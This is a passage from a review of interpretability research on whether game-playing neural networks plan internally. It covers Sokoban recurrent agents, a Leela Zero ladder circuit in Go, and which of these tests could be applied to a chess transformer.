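where $f$ has the same parameters every time. The memory keeps the layout of the board. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. Because $s_{t-1}$ carries over, the network can also continue a calculation from one move to the next.

The DRC learned by trial and error on 900,000 four-box levels, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels. It had no search program and no model of the game's rules. It solved 99 percent of new levels from the same source. A ResNet, a fixed stack of convolutional layers like AlphaZero's, solved 96 percent, so a high solve rate does not require a recurrent network.

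Guez and colleagues tested the effect of extra computation by holding the player still for up to 10 steps at the start of each level while the network kept running. They ran five trained DRCs on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels. The extra steps improved performance by about 5 percent. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory is not laid out like the board, did not improve.

Extra steps may help because the network's memory is blank when a level begins, and the network needs a few steps to fill it with a description of the board. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and looked at which levels benefited. Six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percent. On the levels that the DRC solved only with those steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have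 them.

They also noticed that the player often walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. Adding six idle steps at the start removed about 75 percent of these circles. When they replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the player then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. The circles therefore seem to serve mainly as computing time.

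These results fit planning better than they fit a slow start, because the extra time prevents greedy pushes that spoil the rest of the level. They are weaker evidence of internal search, because a network that slowly extends a single plan would also play better with time to finish it. Taufeeque and colleagues checked whether extra steps help most on levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, examines many positions, and found no correlation. This is slight evidence against search, although the network could search differently from A*.

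### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside another DRC. They trained two kinds of probe to make predictions about each square of the board. One predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the other predicts the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either probe can also predict that this will never happen. The labels come from what the network went on to do in the rest of the level.

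Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes (attempts at a level) and tested them on 1,000 others. Since "never" is the right answer for most squares, they used macro F1, which gives each of the five answers equal weight. These probes scored far higher than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares improved the raw-board probes considerably but barely improved those trained on the network's layers. The network therefore seems to store its plan for a square at that square, in a form that a probe can easily read.

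The predictions that Bush and colleagues drew on the board formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the predictions also became more accurate over 15 extra ticks. In some examples, a longer route replaced a short one that was not feasible.

Bush and colleagues treat these changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans. However, this evidence is qualitative, and a changing route could be the network revising a single plan. They also found routes that grow in parallel, but these can be parts of the same solution, since each of the four boxes needs its own route.

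Their interventions test whether the plan affects behaviour. They made levels with a short and a long way to reach the same result, using 25 layouts of each type in eight orientations, for 200 levels per type. To push the network towards the long route, they changed the activations $g$ at selected squares to

$$g' = g + w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the direction that the probe uses for answer $k$. They added "never" on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random directions of similar size.

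| Layer | Player's route, probe direction | Player's route, random direction | Box's route, probe direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 1 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the player's route are clear, even though the success of random directions varied widely (standard deviations of 33 to 38 points). The intervention marked only the start of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. This is good evidence that the stored plan guides behaviour. We can learn little from it about whether the network had compared the two routes beforehand, because the intervention removed one of them.

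In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the planned direction of a box in ordinary levels from the hardest set. The box moved as intended in 49.3 percent of 24,000 cases. This rose to 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious dead end. When they changed the player's planned direction instead, the same two measures were only 7.1 and 20.7 percent. In most cases, once they stopped forcing a poor plan, the network formed a better one and followed it, which again looks like repair.

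In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' research question, but not the results. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings. They did better on probing than on interventions, and they missed the finding that routes grow from both ends. The agents had no web access, but the original paper may have been in the training data of their underlying language models, so this is only weak evidence of replication.

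### How routes grow and compete

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the DRC, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plan to individual channels and to the weights that connect them. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels store routes. For example, one channel is active on squares from which a box will move right.

To test this classification, they erased what the route channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute their values from the current board. The solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. With 37 randomly chosen route channels, it fell by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

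The weights suggest how the network builds a route:

1. Weights from the input activate route channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each route by one square at a time. The weights for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a failed route and erase it.
4. Where routes for the near future would send a box in different directions from the same square, the channels suppress each other until the strongest remains.

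The third step is a form of backtracking. In a 20 × 20 level, one route grew backward from the target, continued straight through a junction and ended at a wall. Negative values then spread back toward the junction, and a new route grew in the other direction. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network's plan went through the wall.

They repeated the intervention on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making the value positive prevented the fading in 85.1 percent of cases for channels that store distant moves and 48.9 percent for channels that store near-future moves, so the mechanism is more reliable for distant moves. It also needs only one route at a time, because the failed branch can disappear before another replaces it.

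The fourth step is better evidence that the network compares routes. In a level where one box had two equally good routes, both were active after the first ticks, and the one with slightly stronger activation suppressed the other within two steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active. The network had therefore represented both routes at once and selected one.

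To test what this selection depends on, Taufeeque and colleagues made a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and set the network's initial memory so that each route was two squares from completion. The network chose the longer route, which reached the target with a higher activation. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter route was missing two, the network chose the shorter one. In normal play the network usually chooses the shorter route because it has fewer squares to fill in before that route is complete.

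Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to a learned value function. The comparison is reasonable in that a connected route beats a blocked one. But training penalised every step, so a value function should depend on a route's length, and the activations don't. The network thus compares routes by how quickly and strongly they connect, and there is no sign that it estimates each route's total reward.

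This meets the definition of internal search in a limited sense, since the network generates rival routes, tests them against obstacles and keeps one. It is less clear whether the network compares complete solutions, such as different orders in which to move the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how it switches between boxes, and an apparently irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes the plan. In 2024, they concluded with low confidence that the DRC does not search, partly because they found no separate value for each plan. The later results weaken that argument, because routes can compete directly without such values.

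The tests with two routes used specially built levels, so they don't show how often competition between routes decides a move in ordinary play. Four more DRCs, trained from different random starts, developed similar underlying structure: weights that extend routes and, in most of the networks, clear mutual suppression between directions.

Knowing how routes grow also helped researchers correct a failure on larger boards, where activations faded before a long route was complete. The original network could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 × 15. A 20 percent increase in the weights that update its memory let it solve similar levels up to 25 × 25.

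### Ladders in Go

Go provides a different kind of test, in which a network has to judge the result of a long forced sequence of moves. Players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and capture a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with one empty neighbouring point, the defender extends into it, and the attacker closes in again. This repeats, forming a diagonal staircase of stones, until the stones reach the edge and the defender loses the group.

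If one of the defender's stones already stands on the path, the group can connect to it and escape. Go players call such a stone a ladder breaker. A player can check whether a ladder works by imagining every move or by looking along the diagonal for a breaker.

Researchers have studied how this judgment is made by Leela Zero, a Go program that follows the design of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Its strongest network has 40 convolutional blocks with 256 channels each. The researchers made 50 pairs of boards, one board in each pair with a breaker and one without, and measured the probability Leela Zero gave to the move that continues the ladder. The average log-probability was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to probabilities of 39.7 and 3.4 percent.

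They then patched activations from the board with the breaker into the run without it, and measured how much of the difference each patch reproduced:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

Patching channel 118 alone in blocks 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9 percent. This corresponds to a log-probability of about −2.88, or a probability of 5.6 percent. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7 percent.

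Channel 118 also responds about as early as the architecture allows. As in AlphaZero, information travels at most two points per block, so in the researchers' example it needs at least four blocks to get from the breaker to the start of the ladder. By block 4, the channel already differs sharply between the two boards. A ladder takes four turns to advance one point diagonally, so it would need more than 20 turns to reach the breaker. Calculating the ladder turn by turn would probably take more than four blocks.

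The policy takes much longer to form, and the logit lens gave nothing close to the final policy until after block 30. A researcher who used only the lens could therefore conclude that the network evaluates the ladder in much later blocks than it does.

When the researchers moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy changed completely, but channel 118's activations stayed nearly the same. The channel therefore does not detect ladders themselves. It probably responds to the defender's stones along a diagonal, and other parts of the network determine whether those stones matter. The network was also much worse at judging ladders that started shorter or longer than those in the main test. The researchers attribute the errors on longer ladders to their rarity in training. A general procedure for following ladders should depend less on the starting length,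 so these results favour pattern recognition as the explanation.

Much of the mechanism remains unexplained. The researchers identified 154 combinations of block and channel that help produce the signal in channel 118, but their combined effect was only 31.5 percent. They did not determine how the network recognises the start of a ladder, and the later processing spreads over many channels. The main analysis covers ladders in one diagonal direction, although the other directions appear to have similar early channels. Even a complete account would be limited evidence of internal search, because the forced replies leave only one main line to follow.

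### Which tests a chess transformer allows

The square-by-square probes would transfer easily to T82, because it also keeps separate activations for every square. A probe like Bush and colleagues' would predict, for each square, whether a piece will land there within the next few moves, and which one. Unlike Jenner and colleagues' probe, it would not need to be given the first move, so it might reveal several candidate lines at once. But the opponent's choices complicate the labels, so researchers should start with positions where the replies are forced.

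Researchers could also intervene on the plan. In a position with two winning first moves, they could weaken the representation of one follow-up and strengthen the other, then check whether the network changes its first move. They should again compare each move's score with those of unrelated moves, to rule out an effect of the softmax alone. To look for competition like that in the DRC, they could cut the attention links between the squares of the two lines. If the lines suppress each other inside the network, the scores of both first moves should then rise relative to those of other moves.

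The ladder study's paired boards have a chess equivalent. Suppose a pawn is running to promote and the enemy king is chasing it. A network could follow the race move by move or compare the distances. Pairs of boards with the king one square nearer or farther away would help find the relevant activations. But the argument from the speed of information works only for convolutional networks such as AlphaZero, not for T82.

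The DRC's weights are easier to interpret than T82's because the DRC applies the same small set of convolutional weights at every square. T82's attention weights change with the board, so a researcher can't use them in the same way to find a general rule for extending a line.

The extra-computation test does not transfer to T82. Running T82 again on the same input gives the same output, because it has no memory of the first run. Repeating one of its layers would give the next layer activations unlike those it received in training, so any change in the move would be hard to interpret. Networks of different depths can be compared, but their parameters also differ, so the comparison would not show how the same network behaves with more computation.

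T82 also can't finish a partial plan on its next move, whereas a recurrent network can. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) shows that Sokoban networks that carried information from one step to the next did best with two to four layers, while those without this connection benefited from more. A two-layer recurrent network began with less complete plans than a four-layer one but caught up over the next few steps.

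A fixed number of layers does not rule out planning, though. Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan that influences behaviour in a Sokoban ResNet, although not all their findings about the DRC held for the ResNet. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet. Because the test is missing for T82, whether it plans remains an open question.

A transformer that repeats its layers would allow a version of the test. Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, trained one for Sokoban. It applies the same block of layers repeatedly and stops when the policy has almost stopped changing:

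$$D(p_{\ell-1} \,\|\, p_\ell) < \tau$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the policy after loop $\ell$, $D$ is the measure of difference used to train the tuned lens, and $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. The looped network solved about twice as many levels as an ordinary transformer with 16 times as many parameters. Probes predicted the best future pushes more accurately after each loop. In levels it solved, the network used more loops when more pushes remained. As with the DRC, gradual improvement could come from extending a single plan.

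A chess network of this design would be a better subject for the test than T82. Training its policy head on the activations after different numbers of loops should make the intermediate policies more reliable than those from a logit lens. More loops might change little once the policy has settled, so a researcher could stop the network early and record how many loops each puzzle needs. Solution length and the number of plausible replies should vary independently across the puzzles. If puzzles with more replies need more loops at the same solution length, that would be evidence that the network compares lines rather than extending a single one. If they don't need more loops, the network might still be comparing the replies in parallel.
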